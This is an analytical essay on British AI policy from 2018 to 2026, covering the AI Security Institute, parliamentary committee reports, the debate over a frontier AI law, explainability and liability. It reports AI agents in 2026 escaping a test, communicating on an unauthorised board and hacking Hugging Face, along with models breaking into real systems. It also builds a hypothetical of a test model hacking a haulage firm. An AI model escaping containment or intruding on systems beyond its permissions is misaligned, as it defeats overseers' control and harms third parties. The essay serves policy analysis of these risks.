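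### The AI Safety Institute and the Lords' estimates

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. It grew out of a taskforce the government had created earlier in 2023 with £100 million. Its staff examined frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and studied whether the models might escape human control. They had no legal power to demand access to the models, so they depended on agreements with AI companies.

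In February 2024 another group of peers, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, published *Large language models and generative AI*, which argued that this emphasis had gone too far. According to Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024), the committee wanted the government to pay more attention to opportunities and to near-term security and social risks, and feared that a few companies would take control of the market.

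Unlike the 2018 committee, it put time spans on its judgements:

- It thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain and cost tens of billions of pounds was "not likely" within three years, though it could not rule one out.
- It was "almost certain" that no existential risk would materialise within three years, and thought it "highly likely" that none would within ten.

No such catastrophe had happened by early December 2026, with two months of the three years left. This is weak evidence that the estimate was right, because even an event with a one-in-five chance usually does not happen. The ten-year estimate runs until 2034 and is less reassuring than it was, because it left room for some risk within a decade and the models have improved so much since. Still, unlike its predecessor, the 2024 committee put a date on its judgement, so readers can check it and ask for a new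 one when the evidence changes.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In a written statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he argued that Britain could not gain the prosperity it hoped for from AI unless it mitigated the risks, and emphasised national security and protecting people from crime. The institute gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

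Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. This was largely true of its technical work, since research on loss of control continued. But the effects of AI on society had been among the institute's original subjects, and the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the explicit exclusion of bias, one of the "mundane" problems that the 2018 committee had taken most seriously. The government had been planning an advisory centre on data ethics less than seven years before it told its best-known AI body not to work on this part of the subject.

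In January 2026 Clement-Jones called the new name inexplicable and said that it muddled "two distinct concepts". He wanted a definition of safety that included financial, social and mental harm. Lord Leong defended the institute by its results, saying that it had tested more than 30 frontier models and that companies were using its findings to improve their safeguards. It was also distributing up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems under control. Both arguments have some merit. A technical institute does its best work on questions that it can test, and other bodies can study bias. But the government had not maintained those bodies well, as the fate of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation shows.

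The debate also showed how far opinion had moved. The speaker who had earlier not shared Elon Musk's school of thought now talked about keeping control over machines more powerful than people, and wanted binding law "ahead of AGI or superintelligence". Leong told him that some experts thought AGI could arrive by 2030. Three weeks later the Lords held a debate devoted to superintelligent AI, and Lloyd (2026) replied for the government in *Superintelligent AI*.

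### The incidents of 2026

Ministers were by now answering questions about loss of control, though not very fully. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, was asked in February whether the National Risk Register would include it. He replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure rather than a sudden emergency. In March Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, was asked how the government coordinated its preparations, and wrote that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the institute was researching it.

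According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute was one of a few organisations that could examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. But this access depended on the companies' consent. In May an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings that AI could threaten human existence. According to Hansard, the minister began his answer with the rules that apply where people use AI and with new powers over chatbots.

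In July, several OpenAI agents got out of a test. They communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests because a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

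Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what companies had to report after such an incident, and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. She also asked about Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit for Sunak. He had taken a senior lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

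The incidents exposed a gap in the arrangements made at Bletchley. The institute's early access is most useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but the OpenAI agents did damage while the company was still testing them, so a check before release could have come too late.

### How the 2018 statements have fared

| Statement in 2018 | Whose view | Dated forecast? | What had happened by December 2026 |
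|---|---|---|---|
| "Little to no progress" towards AGI | Committee | No, a description | Fair in 2018, now plainly out of date |
| The real risks are "far more mundane, yet still pressing" | Committee | No | Those risks remained, and governments added catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
| Excitement is unlikely to last indefinitely | Committee | No | It had lasted and grown |
| Deep learning may distract from the next big advances | Committee | No | Deep learning produced them |
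| Superintelligence is remote and a distraction | Witnesses | No | Both Houses were debating it |
| AI will strengthen cyber-attacks | Witnesses, accepted by the committee | No | Correct, and AI now carries out attacks too |
| Countries may race and neglect safety | Witnesses, accepted by the committee | No | Largely correct, but companies race as well |

None of these was a dated forecast, so it would be unfair to judge the committee as if it had predicted that AGI would not arrive by 2026. It accurately described the technology of its day, when the programs that could beat anyone at Go could not hold a conversation. With nine months and no powers, the committee also had good reason to concentrate on existing problems, such as biased software and the careless sharing of medical records, and its advice on those would have been useful whatever happened with AGI.

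The stronger complaint is that the committee left the government without a plan in case progress came quickly. It knew this was possible, since it called the pace of AI's growth "unpredictable" and had asked its witnesses to look 20 years ahead. It handled the same uncertainty about jobs well, by asking for continuous study of the labour market as well as the retraining scheme. It could have treated AGI the same way without agreeing with Elon Musk. For example, it could have asked the Turing Institute to report every year on how general AI systems were becoming, and ministers to decide in advance how they would respond if that changed.

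It might not have made much difference. For five years ministers ignored the proposal for a summit, and then they set up the institute within a year of ChatGPT's release, without an earlier plan to draw on. But they did it in a hurry and accepted whatever access the companies would allow.

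## Leaving AI to existing regulators: the advice and its results

The AI Security Institute depends on the goodwill of companies because Britain has no law on frontier AI. The 2018 committee advised against a law covering AI as a whole but attached conditions to that advice. Successive governments have followed the advice more readily than the conditions.

### The advice of 2018 and 2020

Some witnesses to the 2018 inquiry thought existing law was enough for AI, and some wanted Parliament to legislate immediately. Others preferred to add rules in stages, as problems became clear.

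The case against an AI law was mostly practical. Technology would change faster than Parliament could amend the rules, and companies could escape a law on "AI" by calling their products something else, such as analytics. The uses of AI also varied too much for one set of rules, since a misread scan can kill a patient and a bad film recommendation does little harm. Also, few witnesses proposed a specific rule.

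The EU's experience partly supports this. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 with no rules designed for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add some after ChatGPT appeared, but they were able to update the law. The lack of specific proposals was a better reason to wait in 2018 than it is now, because there had been few serious incidents by then to write rules about.

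The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence concluded that "AI-specific regulation is not appropriate at this stage". It thought existing regulators could best judge what their sectors needed. It also wanted the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to look for gaps in the rules, and said regulators must have "adequate resources and powers". It suggested asking the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, for advice on whether regulators had enough money.

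The Liaison Committee took the same view in December 2020, concluding that cross-cutting legislation could not currently deal with the challenges of AI. Its witnesses saw no need to hurry, according to the law firm CMS. The committee thought that policymakers first had to understand the risks better, and that regulators could find the gaps in their own sectors once their staff had some training.

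CMS found it "not entirely clear" what evidence supported this conclusion. The Liaison Committee had itself raised concerns about gaps in the law on facial recognition and on social media companies' use of AI. The Centre had also published a survey of risks and possible gaps in five sectors, from criminal justice to energy. These findings would have justified a short bill on facial recognition without a general law on AI. The committee instead relied on a training course, and ministers gave no date for it.

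### The white paper and the promised bill

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government made the Lords' approach formal policy in a white paper. Regulators were to apply five principles, though they had no legal duty to do so: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of contesting decisions. Ministers expected to create a duty eventually, but Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs that a one-clause bill to do so would be "very peculiar". She wanted to get "a full handle" on the risks first.

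The need to know more was the reason given for waiting in 2018, 2020 and 2023. That is a good reason only if somebody is doing the work of finding out. By 2023 the new institute had begun testing frontier models, but nobody was doing the same for the ordinary uses of AI that the Lords had cared about most.

The regulators did not get much money either. In February 2024 the government gave them £10 million to prepare for AI. In May the Commons science committee agreed that existing regulators should oversee AI, but according to WiredGov it thought the sum was too small, particularly compared with "the UK revenues of leading AI developers". It also wanted the next government to be ready to legislate.

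Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The following winter, ministers agreed that AI-specific legislation was necessary and said they would publish proposals shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. They also planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. But when a member asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, according to UK Parliament.

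Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at Cabinet meetings. Narayan (2026) wrote to a Commons committee in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported that ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. By early December, ministers had not introduced the promised bill.

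### The members who now want a law

Lord Holmes of Richmond lost patience and introduced his own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It would have created an AI Authority to co-ordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps in their responsibilities, the job the 2018 committee had given to the Office for AI. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but the general election stopped it. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025 and was still asking the government for an AI bill in June 2026.

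Lord Clement-Jones moved in the same direction. In 2024 he introduced a bill to control how public authorities use algorithms to make decisions, and by January 2026 he wanted binding law before AGI arrived. The 2018 report advised against legislation only "at this stage", so neither man has really contradicted it. Both seem to have decided that this stage has passed. They were only two of the committee's thirteen members, though one was its chairman.

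### The human rights committee's verdict

In September 2026 a committee of six MPs and six peers tested the reliance on existing regulators on its own ground, the everyday use of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) drew on ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. Its examples of harm included:

- people using AI to make sexualised deepfake images of women and girls;
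- profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people;
- software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause;
- cameras that scan and recognise faces in public places without consent.

Some law already applies to all of these. The committee complained that the law was "patchy and confused" and that no single body co-ordinated the regulators. People often do not know that AI has affected them, and those who find out may not be able to learn why it produced the result it did.

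The committee also objected to how companies divide responsibility. A warehouse that buys software to monitor its staff, for example, may have signed a contract that leaves it liable for the software's mistakes, even though it cannot inspect how the supplier built the system and is poorly placed to correct it. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. It called for an AI Bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and strong penalties. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations would require due diligence from both developers and the organisations that use their systems, and would ban software that infers people's emotions. The new regulator would cover the whole supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

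This is damaging for the 2018 advice, because existing regulators were supposed to handle these cases. The gap on facial recognition is especially damaging, since the Liaison Committee had noticed it almost six years earlier. But the committee's evidence does not settle whether Britain needs a new regulator or only better-funded existing ones, because nobody has properly tried the second option. A new regulator would also overlap with the Information Commissioner and others. One clear advantage over the advisory bodies of 2018 is that ministers could not close a statutory regulator without asking Parliament.

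### The business committee's verdict

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the business department, examined frontier AI in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The report identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Three concern powers that most people would probably assume the government already has.

The AI Security Institute gets access to models only if their developers agree. Companies also have no general duty to report serious incidents to the government, so ministers may learn of one only if the company chooses to tell them. If the institute thinks a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees, no British authority has a clear power to stop the release.

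A parliamentary question had already exposed this last gap in January. According to Hansard, the government was asked how it could delay or prohibit a model that the institute thought could seriously help someone develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan acknowledged that advanced AI could create serious security risks, but he pointed to sectoral laws and to regulation at the point of use, which is too late for a biological weapon.

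The committee proposed combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It asked the government to explain how old and new laws would fit together. The first of the ten gaps, defining acceptable risk, may be the hardest to close. In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

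The committee worked quickly, which is a reason for some caution about its report. The inquiry opened on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who described leaving over safety, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report five weeks later, so it is better on what is missing than on how a regulator would work. However, seven of the eleven members belong to the governing party and had little political reason to embarrass ministers.

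The committee also argued that regulation could help the AI industry, because people would not adopt AI unless they trusted it. In 2018 the fear had been that regulation would hold back a young industry. The MPs cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, but that figure is an optimistic estimate of what adoption might be worth, not evidence that a law would increase it.

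### The government's case

Ministers agree that public trust matters. Narayan told the human rights committee that Britain would benefit from AI only if people trusted it, and that too many people treated safety and innovation as a trade-off. Like the Lords in 2018, he objects to a general AI law, on the similar grounds that AI has many uses and that data protection, competition, equality and online safety law already cover them. According to Hansard, he said in April 2026 that regulation should come at the point of use for "the vast majority" of AI systems, which leaves some room for exceptions.

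The government defends its approach to frontier models by pointing to results. Lloyd told the Lords in January that close collaboration with AI companies had allowed the institute to test their models, "and we think this is the best way to proceed". Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that Britain would be worse off if it legislated and "lost access to the frontier models", Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Officials feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

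The government wants international rules instead. On 30 November Burnham proposed four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which the Lords had asked for in December 2020.

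The worry about access is serious, because an institute can do little without access to the models, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. ORBIT had given the 2018 committee a similar warning. But the closest evidence is mildly against this prediction of how companies would behave. The EU has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the main American companies still sell there, although some have delayed products. Britain is a smaller market, so companies might be less willing to accept similar duties there.

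If the threat of losing access is enough to block any rule, the companies decide the rules. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, argued that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain, according to Constantin. Some of the companies may not object, since Burnham told MPs that people in the AI laboratories had said intervention was needed, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The fear of losing access is also a much better argument against compulsory testing, which could delay a product, than against a duty to report incidents, which places little burden on a company.

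### A model that does harm before release

The 2018 approach assumes that an AI system is used in a particular sector, but a model under development is not yet used in any. Suppose a company in London is testing the hacking skills of a new general-purpose model. A setup mistake leaves the test connected to the internet, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. The model breaks into a haulage firm's computers, copies some drivers' personal records and halts deliveries for two days.

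| Regulator | When it can normally act | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | A company supplies the model as a medical device | No, it has no medical purpose |
| Financial Conduct Authority | A financial firm uses the model | No, no such firm is involved |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | The model is part of an online service that the law covers | No, the public cannot use it yet |
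| Information Commissioner | An organisation mishandles personal data | Perhaps, because of the drivers' records, but only afterwards |
| Health and Safety Executive | An employer's work endangers people | Probably not, unless someone could have been hurt |

The Health and Safety Executive comes closest to having the power to stop an AI system, since its inspectors can halt work that risks serious injury. Parliament gave them that power in 1974, with more conventional workplaces in mind. If the model had broken into a hospital's computer systems, an inspector might have had an unusual case for using it.

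Criminal law would not help much either, because the main hacking offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and nobody at the company knew that. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations such as hospitals, energy companies and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The authorities would mostly learn what had happened to the victims, but would not gain control over how an AI company runs its tests.

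The 2018 arguments are much weaker here. The variety of uses does not matter, because the harm came before there was any use. A company would also find it hard to disguise a frontier model as something else, since only a few firms have the money and computing power to train one. Rules could still go out of date, especially if they applied only to models that needed more than a fixed amount of computing power. But a duty to contain dangerous tests and report serious failures could be written without naming any particular technique. There are also now plenty of specific proposals for rules.

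This is an argument for a narrow law on a few developers, which the 2018 committee never considered. It does not revive the case for regulating all uses of AI, including simple ones such as spam filters. The narrow law would still have limits, because the incidents of July 2026 began in American companies' tests, which a British inspector could not have stopped. At most, Britain could have made safe testing a condition of selling in Britain.

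### Full explanations

The 2018 committee advised against a general rule on AI, but it made one much stricter demand that would have been close to one. In paragraph 105 it said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could have a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. For deep neural networks, this might mean delaying some uses until researchers found a solution. The committee warned in its summary that regulators might otherwise have to prohibit opaque technology in sensitive areas.

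British law requires much less. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone entirely by machine, that person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, challenge the decision and have a human review it. A bank that refuses a loan might say that the applicant's income was too low and that two payments were late. This could be enough for the applicant to correct a mistake, but it does not fully explain how a neural network weighed hundreds of facts. The law lets the bank use the system even if it cannot give a full explanation.

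Language models have made the problem harder to notice, because they can write a fluent explanation for almost any decision, but the explanation may not describe how the decision was actually made. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks directly, but they still cannot fully explain how a leading model reaches a decision.

Taken literally, paragraph 105 would still bar today's leading models from decisions on welfare benefits or medical treatment. That is probably too strict, since doctors and judges cannot fully explain their own thinking either. In 2024 Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, suggested a more practical approach. According to WiredGov, he wanted more testing of models' outputs for unacceptable consequences, because biases may not be visible in how a model is built. A benefits office could do this by comparing decisions on similar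 claims from different groups. This would reveal a pattern of unfairness, but not why the system had refused a particular claimant.

### Who pays for the damage

The 2018 committee found no consensus on whether existing law was adequate when an AI system caused harm. In paragraph 318 it asked the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, to examine the question as soon as possible.

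The Law Commission answered part of it fairly well. With its Scottish counterpart, it spent several years on self-driving vehicles and reported in 2022. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed much of its advice. Under the Act, when a vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally not responsible for how it drives, and a company is responsible instead. But the Commission had begun planning the work before the Lords reported, so the Lords can take little credit for it.

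The Law Commission published a discussion paper on AI in general in July 2025, more than seven years after the Lords committee's request. The paper described situations in which an AI system causes harm and no person is legally responsible, and raised the radical possibility of giving some systems legal personality, as companies have. It made no recommendations. The Commission has since begun to review product liability. The main statute in that area dates from 1987, and it is uncertain whether software alone counts as a product.

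Other committees have had to raise the issue again. In 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for a legal review of liability, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Both committees that reported in 2026 found the present law inadequate.

This matters for the haulage firm, which has no contract with the AI company. The 1987 Act does not cover damage to a business's property or its lost profits. The firm could sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that the company had been careless, and English courts rarely award compensation for purely financial losses. Without insurance, the firm might well have to pay for the two lost days itself.
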